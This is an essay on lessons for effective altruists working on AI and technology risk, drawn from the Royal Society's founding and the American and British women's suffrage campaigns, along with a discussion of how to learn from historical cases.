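# What Effective Altruists Working on Technology Risk Can Learn from Past Social Movements

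## Effective altruism, technology risk and the search for precedents

Effective altruism is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find and carry out the actions that help others most. It took shape in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective. At first the movement focused mostly on global poverty, through bed nets against malaria, deworming tablets and cash for poor households. It now has local groups and conferences around the world, but no leader or spokesperson. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which members were highly educated and on average 32 years old, and about 69% were male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning.

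Technology risk here means the risk that an advanced technology causes a global catastrophe, up to human extinction. Ord was already worried about it in 2009, when MacAskill thought his friend was "literally insane", as MacAskill recalled in their joint 2016 keynote. Many members, including MacAskill, later came to share Ord's concern. They reasoned that if future people matter as much as present ones, and there may be vastly more of them, then the end of humanity would be worse than almost anything else, and even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal. This view is called longtermism. Many members came to see advanced AI as a leading danger, and a good number went to work on AI safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

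The movement's largest donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The foundation has no staff and works through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the grantmaker's total for 2025 at over $1 billion, more than $200 million of it from other donors. Its spending on AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* projects over $1 billion for 2026. The next largest funders in 2025 were Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, at $35 million,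 according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses. Most of the movement's money goes to causes other than AI safety. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that roughly 50% goes to global health and 30% to catastrophic risks of all kinds, up from about 20% in 2024.

Until November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was also one of the biggest funders, as *The toxic ideology of longtermism* notes. Its bankruptcy, and the fraud conviction of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, badly damaged the movement. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism describes a recovery, though the movement faces attacks from two directions. Officials in the Trump administration treat it as a lobby for AI regulation, while Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too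 Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that it has grown too close to the AI companies. Williams's complaint has some force, because the next large round of safety funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. MacAskill himself, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), sees the movement at a crossroads and wants it to work on the whole transition to a world with human-level AI, not only safety research.

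### Terms for describing a movement

A social movement is a sustained, organised effort by many people to change policy, institutions or norms, largely from outside government. An intellectual movement, such as the one formed by the economists who brought randomised trials into foreign aid, is an organised effort to change what scholars or experts believe and how they work. Effective altruism has been both, and its work on technology risk draws on the strategies of both.

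An inside strategy seeks change through expert advice, lobbying, staff positions and negotiation with officials and companies. The Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, a coalition that lobbied the US Congress for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, worked this way. An outside strategy seeks change through public pressure, including protest, boycotts, petitions, mass membership and elections. British opponents of the slave trade used this strategy when they refused to buy slave-grown sugar. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how their boycott crossed social and religious lines.

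Most movements have a radical flank, a group with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest, which may help or harm the moderates. Just Stop Oil, whose members blocked roads and threw soup at a van Gogh painting, was a radical flank to the older British charities that lobby on climate. A trigger event is a sudden event, such as an accident or a scandal, that draws mass attention to an issue. In 1961, doctors found that the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The news revived a stalled drug-safety bill in the US Congress, which passed it the next year.

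An epistemic community is a network of experts who share a view of a problem and advise governments on it, like the marine scientists who guided Mediterranean countries towards joint limits on pollution in the 1970s. A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, either set by law or simply observed in practice. The International Whaling Commission's halt to commercial whaling, in force since 1986, is a formal moratorium. Field building, which accounts for much of Coefficient Giving's AI spending, means deliberately growing a young area of research or advocacy by funding people, courses, conferences and centres.

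The counterfactual effect of a movement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a law has a 50% chance of passing with a campaign and a 30% chance without one, the campaign adds 20 percentage points. In a hundred such cases, fifty laws would pass, but thirty of them would have passed anyway (assuming that no campaign sinks a law that would otherwise have passed), so the campaign made the difference in only two of every five wins. The effect can also be negative. If a campaign irritates legislators and lowers the chance from 30% to 25%, it hurts its own cause, even though a quarter of such laws would still pass.

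### The founders' own comparisons

Effective altruists have looked for historical precedents almost from the start. In his keynote at the movement's 2016 conference in San Francisco, Ord compared effective altruism to the scientific revolution, suggesting that it changes how people try to do good much as that revolution changed how they looked for truth. The comparison is debatable, but he used it to show how slowly the scientific method spread. Medieval scholars looked up answers in Aristotle, whereas the scientists of the 1600s had a method for finding them. Ord reckoned that this method took about two hundred years to reach medicine and reached foreign aid only in the 1990s. Aid experts had long argued, without evidence from trials, over whether to charge a small price for bed nets so that people would value them, but when researchers ran the trials, free nets did better.

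His other comparison bears more directly on technology. Ord said that natural dangers such as asteroids carry less than a tenth of a percent chance of human extinction per century. In the 1950s and 1960s, thermonuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and an anti-nuclear movement arose immediately. He called concern about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future, a natural generalisation of that cause, because it extends worry about the bomb to the next such technology. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) adds that the discussion faded with the Cold War, but he takes the episode as evidence that existential risk can rouse concern among both elites and ordinary people. This evidence is limited, because the bomb had already destroyed two cities when people began to march against it. Whether people will protest against newer technologies before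 a first disaster remains an open question.

MacAskill's half of the keynote was about moral blindness. He argued that every generation has committed grave wrongs that seemed normal at the time. Aristotle spent his life thinking about ethics, yet it did not occur to him that keeping slaves might be wrong. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to notice all its wrongs, so MacAskill proposed that the movement look for "Cause X", a moral problem as important as any now known that nobody has yet clearly conceived. He also considered what would happen if the movement, which was doubling about every 18 months, kept growing at that rate for a decade. GiveWell, its main charity evaluator, and Open Philanthropy would then be moving more than $10 billion a year. He thought this very unlikely, and it did not happen. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called,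 directed a little over $1 billion, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports grants of $418 million.

By 2022 MacAskill had a fuller precedent in the British campaign against the slave trade. His book *What We Owe the Future* uses the campaign to argue that moral change depends on what particular people choose to do. Wyman-McCarthy, a historian of antislavery, finds the book well grounded in current scholarship on why the campaign arose, but thinks MacAskill is less interested in how it succeeded. MacAskill draws one lesson from the campaign's course, that people should keep promoting unpopular ideas despite ridicule, and Wyman-McCarthy considers it more motivational than strategic. MacAskill keeps a picture on his desk of Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who staged guerrilla theatre against slave owners and was mocked by his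 contemporaries.

Rose Hadshar set out a more systematic programme in 2022, after three months of part-time work on the history of social movements. The EA Forum's *Social and intellectual movements*, an index of the movement's writing on its predecessors, lists the result. Hadshar gave four reasons for the work.

- **To do good.** Effective altruists can copy what worked elsewhere and drop what failed.
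- **To watch for harm.** The movement seeks power and influence, and some earlier groups that did so caused terrible damage.
- **To notice blind spots.** People who know where they stand in history find it easier to stay humble and to see what they are missing.
- **To understand the world.** Movements such as environmentalism are part of how society now works.

Some of these aims require stronger evidence than others. A single movement that drifted from its values, or became partisan against its founders' wishes, is enough to show that this happens and is worth guarding against. Copying a tactic requires stronger evidence, because it depends on knowing that the tactic caused the movement's success.

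### Why lessons are hard to draw

For *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, Harris (2019) reviewed work by philosophers, historians, sociologists and psychologists on historical causes, and came to trust individual cases less. Harris was then a researcher at the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how societies widen the circle of beings whose interests count. A hypothetical law shows why one case is weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that campaigns raise the law's chance of passing from 30% to 50% or that they do nothing and it stays at 30%. The law passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that campaigns work rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. That modest gain disappears if the analyst picked the case because the law had passed, since such a case would have ended in success under either hypothesis.

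The forum post *Reference movements for Effective Altruism* points out that most past movements of the size effective altruism then was have probably left no record, so many failures are missing from view. The replies mention one that did leave a record. The French philosopher Auguste Comte, who coined the word "altruism" in the nineteenth century, wanted to make ethics a science and founded a church with daily rituals to promote it. It influenced George Eliot but is now largely forgotten. Anyone who studies abolition and leaves out Comte will be too optimistic about how organised altruism tends to turn out.

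Even a well-documented success has many causes, which makes it hard to tell how much activists contributed. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. Research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, but historians still disagree about how much the activists mattered. Christopher Leslie Brown, on whose work MacAskill relies, holds that the American Revolution made the movement possible by turning slavery into something each side could blame on the other. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He also thinks the movement would have looked different if Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's chief organiser, had died of smallpox at six, but that there is no way to know how. Strategists want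 to know how much difference a leading activist makes, and even the scholar who has done most to show that abolition was not inevitable does not offer an answer for Clarkson.

Correlations alone do not show what a movement caused. Harris cites the sociologist Marco Giugni, who found that environmental protest and federal environmental spending in the United States moved in opposite directions. Either could have caused the other, but both largely followed the presidency, with protest rising and spending falling under Republicans. Larger samples are more informative. William Gamson compared 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that 68% of those that did not aim to displace their opponents won new advantages, against 6% of those that did. Harris expects a gap that wide to recur in other movements. But it may be weaker evidence about tactics than it seems, because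 groups that aim to displace their opponents are demanding what those opponents are least likely to grant.

The analyst's own biases can also distort the lessons drawn from history. Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that one would have predicted what happened, is real but fairly weak; a meta-analysis of 122 studies that Harris cites found an average correlation of only 0.17. Choosing cases that support a preferred conclusion looks like the bigger problem. In *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*, JamesÖz (2025) observes that advocates of disruption cite the Freedom Riders, while advocates of lobbying cite the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, which was part of the same movement. JamesÖz, who works at Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, recommends setting the criteria for relevant cases before looking at any, and asking how credible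 a finding would seem if it supported the other side.

One commenter thought this too humble, because movements that worked had reasons for working. Civil rights protesters broke the laws they opposed, and police violence showed onlookers what those laws were like, whereas throwing soup on a painting has no such logic. JamesÖz answered that luck and timing matter too, since the founders of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, had tried very similar campaigns a year before its launch without much success. The two positions are compatible, because a tactic can suit its circumstances and still fail most of the times people try it. That is a further reason to study many cases.

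*Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (Harris, 2021) explains how the Sentience Institute tries to learn from past movements. Its researchers choose movements that resemble the ones they hope to advise, using a list of features: whether there is a clear group of beneficiaries, whether those people or their allies lead the movement, how recent and how well funded it is, and whether it wants something unprecedented or defends the status quo. They work mostly from historians' books, using original documents only to fill gaps. Each study separates the chronology from the lessons so that readers can check one against the other. The researchers ask whether a factor probably played a part, but usually do not estimate how large a part. They treat a movement's success as weak evidence for its tactics and its failure as weak evidence against them, and give real weight only to patterns that recur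 across movements. They also publish lessons that they may reject after studying other cases, because publishing only the lessons they agree with would mislead readers.

Harris emphasizes who leads a movement. Extinction Rebellion's strategists modeled it on the suffragettes, the American civil rights movement and the Indian independence movement, in which people demanded something for themselves. Harris classes environmentalism as a movement of allies, who act mainly on behalf of others, and suggests this may be one reason why three years of protest had arguably won Extinction Rebellion only one of its three goals. Campaigning on technology risk does not fit neatly into either type. A global catastrophe would kill the campaigners along with everyone else, so they are acting for themselves. But on the longtermist view, most of the people who stand to gain have not been born and cannot campaign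 for themselves.

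## The scientific revolution and the founding of the Royal Society

The scientific revolution was a change in how Europeans studied nature between about 1500 and 1700, as observation, experiment and calculation replaced the authority of ancient authors. The Royal Society of London, which first met in 1660 and still exists, was one of the main institutions to come out of this change. Ord credited much of the revolution to Francis Bacon and compared effective altruism with the whole of it. The Society's history is a good test of that comparison because Bacon wrote a plan for organised science and others tried to carry it out.

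### From Bacon's plan to a royal charter

Bacon was a lawyer and politician who became Lord Chancellor of England. In his *New Organon* (1620), he complained that the Aristotelian philosophy of the universities produced nothing useful, while the mechanical arts kept improving. The philosopher Rose-Mary Sargent points out in *From Bacon to Banks* (2011) that he did not invent experiment, and he openly acknowledged his debt to inventors, chemists and gardeners. His contribution was to argue that philosophy should be rebuilt on their kind of knowledge. He wanted "light-bearing" experiments, which reveal causes but may have no use in themselves, as well as "fruit-bearing" ones, which are immediately useful. He also treated useful results as evidence, since someone who can reliably produce an effect has probably understood its cause. Because every investigator has prejudices and unreliable senses,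 he wanted many people to work together and correct one another.

Bacon's story *New Atlantis*, published in 1627, the year after he died, describes a research institute called Salomon's House. Some of its fellows travel abroad to collect inventions, some search through books, and others try new experiments or arrange the results in tables. Senior fellows then design further experiments, and the most senior draw general laws from them. The fellows also decide which discoveries to keep secret. Bacon thought that gathering the facts for such a science was expensive work, fit for a king. He also sought religious support, arguing that God had written two books, scripture and nature, and that Christians had a duty to study both. But he did not win the backing of the king, the church or the public.

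The next generation took up the plan. In the 1640s and 1650s Samuel Hartlib and John Dury led a circle of reformers who wanted universities to teach chemistry, anatomy and farming. The circle came to include the poet John Milton, the physician William Petty, the chemist Robert Boyle and Boyle's sister, Lady Ranelagh. From about 1645, during the civil war, a group in London met weekly to discuss the "New Philosophy". MacTutor's *The Royal Society* quotes the mathematician John Wallis, who recalled that the group set a day and hour for meetings, enforced them with a penalty and collected a weekly contribution towards the cost of experiments. Around 1648 Wallis and the clergyman John Wilkins moved to Oxford and began similar meetings there. The Londoners continued to meet at Gresham College until 1658, when soldiers took over their rooms.

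Charles II returned from exile in May 1660. On 28 November, after a lecture at Gresham College by the astronomer and architect Christopher Wren, twelve men decided to found a society. They listed forty others to invite, and thirty-five joined. MacTutor's account classes nineteen of these as men of science. The other sixteen were statesmen, soldiers, administrators, antiquarians and one or two literary men. Sir Robert Moray, who had been in exile with Charles, took the idea to the king, and a week later the members heard that he approved. Charles granted a charter in 1662 and a second in 1663, which named him as founder. He also gave the Society a silver mace, but no regular income.

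The charter let the Society correspond with foreigners on scientific subjects, and its secretary, the German-born Henry Oldenburg, made this his life's work. In 1665 he started a monthly journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*, which he paid for himself, hoping for a profit, though he probably lost money. Despite the royal permission to correspond, the government locked him in the Tower of London for about two months in 1667, during a war with the Dutch, because of his letters. The Society was short of money for decades. When Isaac Newton finished the *Principia*, it had already spent its book budget on a history of fishes, so the astronomer Edmond Halley paid the printer.

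### Working rules

The Society appointed Robert Hooke as Curator of Experiments in 1662 and expected him to bring three or four experiments to every meeting. The fellows watched, argued about what they had seen and kept a register of the results. Their motto was *Nullius in verba*, which the Royal Society takes to mean "take nobody's word for it". A fellow could not win an argument by quoting Aristotle against the result of an experiment they had all watched.

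Oldenburg's journal gave people a reason to share their discoveries, because a dated report established who had made a discovery first and so secured them the credit. Refereeing began only in 1832, though people often think it was part of the original design.

The early fellows had taken opposite sides in a civil war. Wilkins had married Oliver Cromwell's sister, and Wallis had deciphered captured royalist letters for Parliament. They now sat with Moray, whose king Cromwell had kept in exile during the 1650s. To keep the peace, they avoided certain subjects. According to Thomas Sprat, in *The History of the Royal Society* (1667), the fellows stayed away from politics, morality and oratory because these would lead them into "talking, instead of working". They discussed God only as the maker of the natural world.

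Peter Harrison's *Religion and the Early Royal Society* shows that this rule was much narrower than a ban on religion. When the founders promised not to "meddle" with divinity, "meddle" could still mean "fight", and "divinity" meant the doctrines over which Christians had been killing each other, such as the sacraments and church government. The charter of 1663 dedicated the Society's work to the glory of God, and Sprat called his defence of experiment on Christian grounds the weightiest part of his book. But the Society commissioned that book to answer its critics and supervised its contents, so it is better evidence of how the fellows wished to appear than of how they usually behaved.

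Members of the Royal Society disagreed about openness. Hooke and others argued that members had a duty to hold back knowledge that could do harm, a concern effective altruists now discuss as "information hazards". Boyle had once published an appeal for the free sharing of medical recipes, yet he kept some of his own processes secret to trade with alchemists. He also thought that craftsmen would stop talking to the Society if it printed their methods.

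The Society's membership was narrower than its rhetoric suggested. Sprat boasted of contributions from mechanics, merchants and ploughmen but admitted that most fellows were gentlemen, which he defended by arguing that tradesmen would chase profits too soon. Women could not become fellows until 1945. The Society's survival was also uncertain. It had 150 fellows in May 1663 and more than 200 by 1675, but only about 100 by 1690, according to MacTutor. Londoners laughed at Thomas Shadwell's play *The Virtuoso* (1676), whose hero spends two thousand pounds on microscopes to study the eels in vinegar and has bottled country air sent to his house to avoid travelling.

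### Rival explanations

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, looks for the causes across Europe. Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, describes a market in which rulers and nobles competed to employ famous scholars, and scholars competed for fame. In 1666 both Louis XIV and the king of Poland offered posts to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany kept him by making him court mathematician. Scholars' reputations were decided by their peers in the Republic of Letters, an informal network that spread across Europe by correspondence and print, and they gained no standing in it from discoveries they kept secret. Europe's political division protected them, because an author in trouble could publish abroad or move. The Jesuits, for example, would have liked to suppress the astronomy of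 Copernicus but could not do so north of the Alps.

In this market, Mokyr casts Bacon and Newton as "cultural entrepreneurs", people who change what others believe. The Mises Institute's *Cultural Entrepreneurship* quotes his fuller definition, in which they create "epistemic focal points" on which people can coordinate their beliefs. Many scholars in the early 1600s doubted Aristotle, but a doubter gained little by adopting a method that nobody else used. Bacon's books gave them a common programme, and Newton later showed how much such work could achieve. The economist Enrico Spolaore (2019), in *Commanding Nature by Obeying Her*, finds Mokyr's wider argument about culture persuasive. The Mises Institute's essay calls the idea of the cultural entrepreneur somewhat undertheorised, which seems fair, because cultural entrepreneurs are much easier to identify afterwards than at the time. When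 Bacon died, for example, he was a disgraced official who had been convicted of taking bribes, and nobody would fund his plan.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that Puritan values, including useful work, close observation and distrust of tradition, helped to raise the standing of science in England. He did not think Puritanism was necessary for science, or enough to produce it. Part of his evidence was Dorothy Stimson's finding that, of the 87 fellows of the Royal Society in 1662 whose religious allegiance could be established, about half had some Puritan background. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Puritans had dominated English public life for most of the previous two decades, so many educated men outside the Society would have had a similar background. Many Puritans also rejoined the Church of England after 1660, and later historians who counted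 the members again found them mostly moderate or Anglican.

Harrison thinks the counting matters less than the arguments that Protestants of many kinds used to defend science. Hooke, for example, wrote that inherited corruption makes people prone to error and that experiment is the remedy. Charles Webster, another historian, traced much of the scientific activity before 1660 to Puritans who expected the world to end soon and wanted to reform society before it did. This evidence suggests that religion did much to make science respectable when it was new and seemed odd, though Merton probably tied the effect too closely to Puritans.

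In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer use the dispute between Boyle and the philosopher Thomas Hobbes to examine why anyone believed the experimenters. Boyle's pump, which Hooke had helped to build, drew the air out of a glass globe. Very few people owned one, so Boyle ran experiments in front of witnesses and wrote reports so detailed, failures included, that readers could feel they had been in the room. He asked witnesses and readers to agree on the facts, but not necessarily on the causes. Hobbes replied that the pump leaked, that the Society chose who could watch, and that observation without certain knowledge of causes was not philosophy. He also distrusted any group that claimed an authority independent of the state.

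Shapin and Schaffer argue that Boyle's approach won partly because it suited England after the civil war, by showing how people could disagree without fighting. In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Shapin added that fellows trusted a gentleman's word because they supposed that a man of independent means had no reason to lie. The assistants who did much of the work usually went unnamed. This account explains the Society's manners well, but it is less able to explain why experimental science also succeeded in Florence and Paris, where the rulers were absolute and there had been no similar political settlement after a civil war.

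They disagree less than they seem to, because Mokyr mainly explains why nobody could stop the new science, Merton why the English came to respect it, and Shapin and Schaffer why the fellows accepted each other's reports. None of them measures how much the Society added. Louis XIV's government set up a salaried academy in Paris in 1666, six years after the first meeting at Gresham College, and Bacon was not the only writer of his time to propose cooperative laboratories. England would probably have had some scientific academy without him, perhaps later and in a different form.

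### A general theory of intellectual movements

Sociologists have also tried to explain when such efforts succeed. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, count an effort as an intellectual movement only if the mainstream of its field finds its proposals contentious. They regard these movements as political because any change in ideas also changes who gets posts, money and attention. They propose that a movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the direction of their field. They think it is more likely to succeed if it has funding, jobs and other resources, if its members have places to meet possible recruits regularly, and if they connect their ideas to what people in the field already care about.

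This fits the difference between Bacon and his successors fairly well. Bacon had high rank, a grievance against the universities and a religious argument for experiment, but he had no research money and his followers had nowhere to meet. The founders of 1660 had Gresham College, recruits from Oxford, wealthy members such as Boyle and a friend at court. They also had little money, which suggests that meeting places and social standing mattered more than money in this case.

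The fit is only weak support for the theory. Its conditions are broad, and it is hard to tell whether an idea "resonates" except by watching people take it up. Frickel was modest about the theory in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI. Asked who might apply the theory, Frickel answered that the product was "still under development". But he insisted that it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science. In his view, ideas win when their champions build alliances for them. The history of chemistry suggests a limit to that view. The theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston had plenty of established supporters in the eighteenth century, and chemists still gave it up after Antoine Lavoisier's experiments.

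### Testing Ord's comparison

The scientific revolution as a whole was not a movement with a goal. Copernicus died in 1543 and Newton was born in 1642, and they shared no common project. Mokyr writes that the success of Europe's market for ideas came from "neither design nor intent" and resulted from many people pursuing patrons and reputations. The Royal Society, by contrast, counts as a small intellectual movement because its founders had a programme, recruited for it and lobbied a king. Mokyr (2017), in *Bottom up or top down*, argues that even the Industrial Revolution drew both its ideas and its craft skills from small elites.

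Bacon inspired the founders of the Royal Society but did not lead them. He died in 1626, sixteen years before Newton was born and thirty-four years before the Society first met. He therefore could not have synthesised Newton's ideas with those of Copernicus and Galileo, or helped to set up the Society, as Ord said in his keynote, according to Ord and MacAskill's transcript. The Society was also much more loosely organised than Bacon's Salomon's House. It had no large paid staff or settled division of labour, and its journal belonged to the secretary. Anyone who takes Bacon as a model for planning should allow for how much other people changed his plan.

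Ord also oversimplifies a little when he says that science took two hundred years to reach medicine. He dates the change to the late 1800s and names Ignaz Semmelweis, John Snow, Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch. Before them, he says, doctors were mostly messing about or deferring to authority. But James Jurin, a secretary of the Royal Society, compared death rates from natural and inoculated smallpox in the 1720s, and the naval surgeon James Lind tested treatments for scurvy on twelve sailors in 1747. Ord is closer to the truth about results. Mokyr notes that Paracelsus and his followers rejected ancient medicine without obviously doing their patients much good, and the great gains came only with germ theory. Engineers were quicker than doctors. By 1712 Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine driven by air pressure, which Boyle had studied fifty years before. The delay depended heavily on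 the subject, but even the fast cases took decades, which is too long for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years and need a method to spread before then.

Another problem with the analogy between the true and the good is that the Society's members kept morality and politics off their agenda. They had just lived through a war over such subjects and expected them to produce endless argument. Effective altruists cannot avoid these subjects. Trials could settle whether to charge for bed nets, but no trial can show how much the lives of future people should count, or whether nets matter more than research on AI safety. Even the early fellows' shared aim, the common good, later changed. Sargent describes how Joseph Banks, president from 1778 to 1820, put national interests first when they conflicted with international ones and used science to serve trade and empire, including the settlement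 of Australia.

Critics have also questioned the scientific authority that the comparison seems to lend to effective altruists. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes Ord's line early in a study of the movement's work on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. Drawing on more than 200 interviews, some from earlier projects, it argues that effective altruists use rankings and estimates to claim expertise and to change who counts as an expert. For instance, specialists had coined the term "neglected tropical diseases" to set certain illnesses apart from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. A researcher for Giving What We Can, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics, grouped them all together because all were underfunded. Some scientists and founders working on lab-grown meat welcomed the movement's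 money but complained of outsiders who trusted "some little, tiny equation".

Taillandier and her co-authors see AI safety as a case of donors helping to create the experts on whom they then rely. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly because few people with relevant expertise endorsed its mission. A few years later, now at Open Philanthropy, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the institute's own staff. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority and went on to fund the institute. Taillandier and her co-authors also report that effective altruists are often frank about the limits of their numbers; one interviewee called expected values "kind of like magic numbers".

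Effective altruists are not wrong just because they are outsiders. The early fellows of the Royal Society were lawyers, merchants, physicians and landowners, and the professors they challenged had far better credentials. Karnofsky may well have been right that there was no established field to consult. The main difference between the two groups is how they could discover their mistakes. If a fellow doubted one of Boyle's results, someone could repeat the air-pump experiment the following week. Researchers can also test many claims about AI by experimenting on existing models, but nobody can rerun the arrival of advanced AI to check an estimate of how likely it was to kill everyone.

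## Votes for women in the United States and Britain

The American campaign for women's suffrage, the right to vote, is a little closer to an experiment than the founding of the Royal Society, which happened only once. Each state set its own voting rules, so suffragists ran much the same campaign in dozens of states, winning in some and losing in others. The movement lasted from 1848 to 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment to the Constitution barred the states from denying anyone the vote because of sex. In Britain, only Parliament could change who voted in national elections. Women there began an organised campaign in the 1860s and won the vote on restricted terms in 1918 and on the same terms as men in 1928.

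### The American split of 1869

Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott met in London in 1840, at an antislavery conference that refused to seat women as delegates. Eight years later they called a women's rights convention in the small town of Seneca Falls, New York, and 300 people came. Stanton had rewritten the Declaration of Independence as a list of women's grievances. The meeting passed her resolutions unanimously except for the demand for the vote, which passed narrowly, as Mead recounts in *The Woman Suffrage Movement in the United States* (2018). That demand seemed extreme even among reformers, at a time when the law still merged a married woman's political and economic identity into her husband's.

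Many suffragists were also abolitionists, and after the Civil War they tried to win votes for Black men and for all women together. But the Fourteenth Amendment introduced the word "male" into the Constitution, and the Fifteenth protected Black men's right to vote but did nothing for women. Lucy Stone, her husband Henry Blackwell and most prominent Black activists supported the Fifteenth anyway. They thought that Black men needed the vote more urgently, and that adding women might sink the amendment. Stanton and her ally Susan B. Anthony opposed it. They had already accepted help from George Francis Train, a rich Democrat and outspoken racist, during the 1867 campaign in Kansas, where voters rejected separate referendums on votes for Black men and votes for women.

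By the end of 1869 there were two national organisations. Stanton and Anthony's wanted a federal amendment and also took up divorce law and the problems of working women, while Stone's concentrated on the vote and on state constitutions. They merged in 1890 as the National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA). The split may not have been the reason for the slow progress before then, since the merged organisation did not do much better at first. After Utah and Idaho in 1896, no other state gave women the full vote until 1910.

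### Allies and enemies in the states

In 1916 Carrie Chapman Catt, who twice led NAWSA, counted 480 suffrage campaigns aimed at state legislatures and 41 referendums, which had produced nine victories, all in the West. The earliest western success came in 1869, when Wyoming Territory gave women the vote without any organised movement. Mead thinks this was most likely because its Democratic legislators hoped to embarrass the Republican governor, who signed the bill.

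Elsewhere suffragists needed allies. Their largest was the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874 to fight alcohol. Its leader, Frances Willard, presented the vote as "home protection" against drunken husbands, which brought in women who would never have joined a radical cause. Some of them had begun with nonpolitical work. Petroff found that protests against saloons after the Civil War, and later petitions to Congress for women's suffrage, were more likely in places where women had sewn clothes and preserved food for the Union Army.

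The alliance with the temperance movement also gave suffragists a rich enemy, since brewers and saloon owners assumed that women would vote for prohibition. In Ohio in 1912, the liquor interests publicly boasted that they had defeated the suffrage referendum. Abigail Scott Duniway, who led the campaign in Oregon, tried to avoid this opposition by keeping temperance at a distance and lobbying quietly, which she called the "still hunt". Oregon's voters repeatedly rejected suffrage until 1912, when younger women had taken over the state organisation and campaigned openly.

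Working-class men were harder to win over. Many disliked being called drunken immigrants by the middle-class women who wanted their votes. Suffragists made progress once working women joined the campaign and argued that the ballot would protect female wage earners. California's referendum of 1911 passed by 3,587 votes, and the organisers credited a large rise in urban working-class support since their defeat in 1896. Farmers' support had similarly helped suffragists in Colorado and Idaho in the 1890s, when the Populists, a farmers' party, were strong there.

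These alliances affected what suffragists said. The historian Aileen Kraditor argued in 1965 that suffragists moved from "justice", the claim that women had an equal right to vote, to "expediency", the claim that women's votes would achieve something else, such as closing saloons. Newman (2015), in *Reflections on Aileen Kraditor's Legacy*, reports that specialists no longer believe the two periods were firmly divided, though many still use the distinction. Suffragists used both kinds of argument throughout.

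### Why some states said yes

*How Movements Win*, by the sociologists McCammon, Campbell and colleagues (2001), examines the state campaigns between 1866 and 1919. Women won significant voting rights in 29 states before the federal amendment. The paper uses event history analysis, which follows each state year by year until it grants the vote, to estimate which conditions raised the chance that a state would do so. The analysis includes states that had not granted the vote by 1919.

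McCammon and her co-authors list four kinds of cause. Three came from existing theories: a movement's organisation and resources, the way it framed its arguments, and political openings. They added "gendered opportunities", meaning changes in women's position that made legislators and voters readier to accept them as citizens, and the results supported this addition. According to McConnaughy's (2013) summary in *Bringing Politics Back In*, the study attributes success to instability or conflict between the parties, which left politicians more open to new demands, and to women's changing economic and political standing, which made the idea of women voting less controversial. Suffragists could do little about either in the short run.

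Later work gives less support to the idea that organisation won the vote. *Stirring Up Suffrage Sentiment* (McCammon, 2000) had found that resources and well-framed arguments helped state suffrage organisations to form. But Mowery (2006), who had co-written the 2001 study, found in *The Impact of National Resources on State Woman Suffrage Outcomes* that help from the national organisation did not make a state more likely to grant the vote once other conditions were taken into account. This does not quite prove that the help was wasted, because if NAWSA sent most of it to the hardest campaigns, it could have done some good without showing up in the figures.

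In *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, the economists Braun and Kvasnicka (2011) argue that women won the vote early in the American West largely because there were so few of them. In 1870 the West had 330 men for every 100 women aged 15 to 49, compared with 95 in the Northeast. Where women were scarce, men gave up little power by letting them vote, and might even attract more of them. Braun and Kvasnicka find that the sex ratio predicts the timing of suffrage better than anything else they tested. They find it odd to emphasise suffrage organisations, since the early victories came in a region with rather little organised activity.

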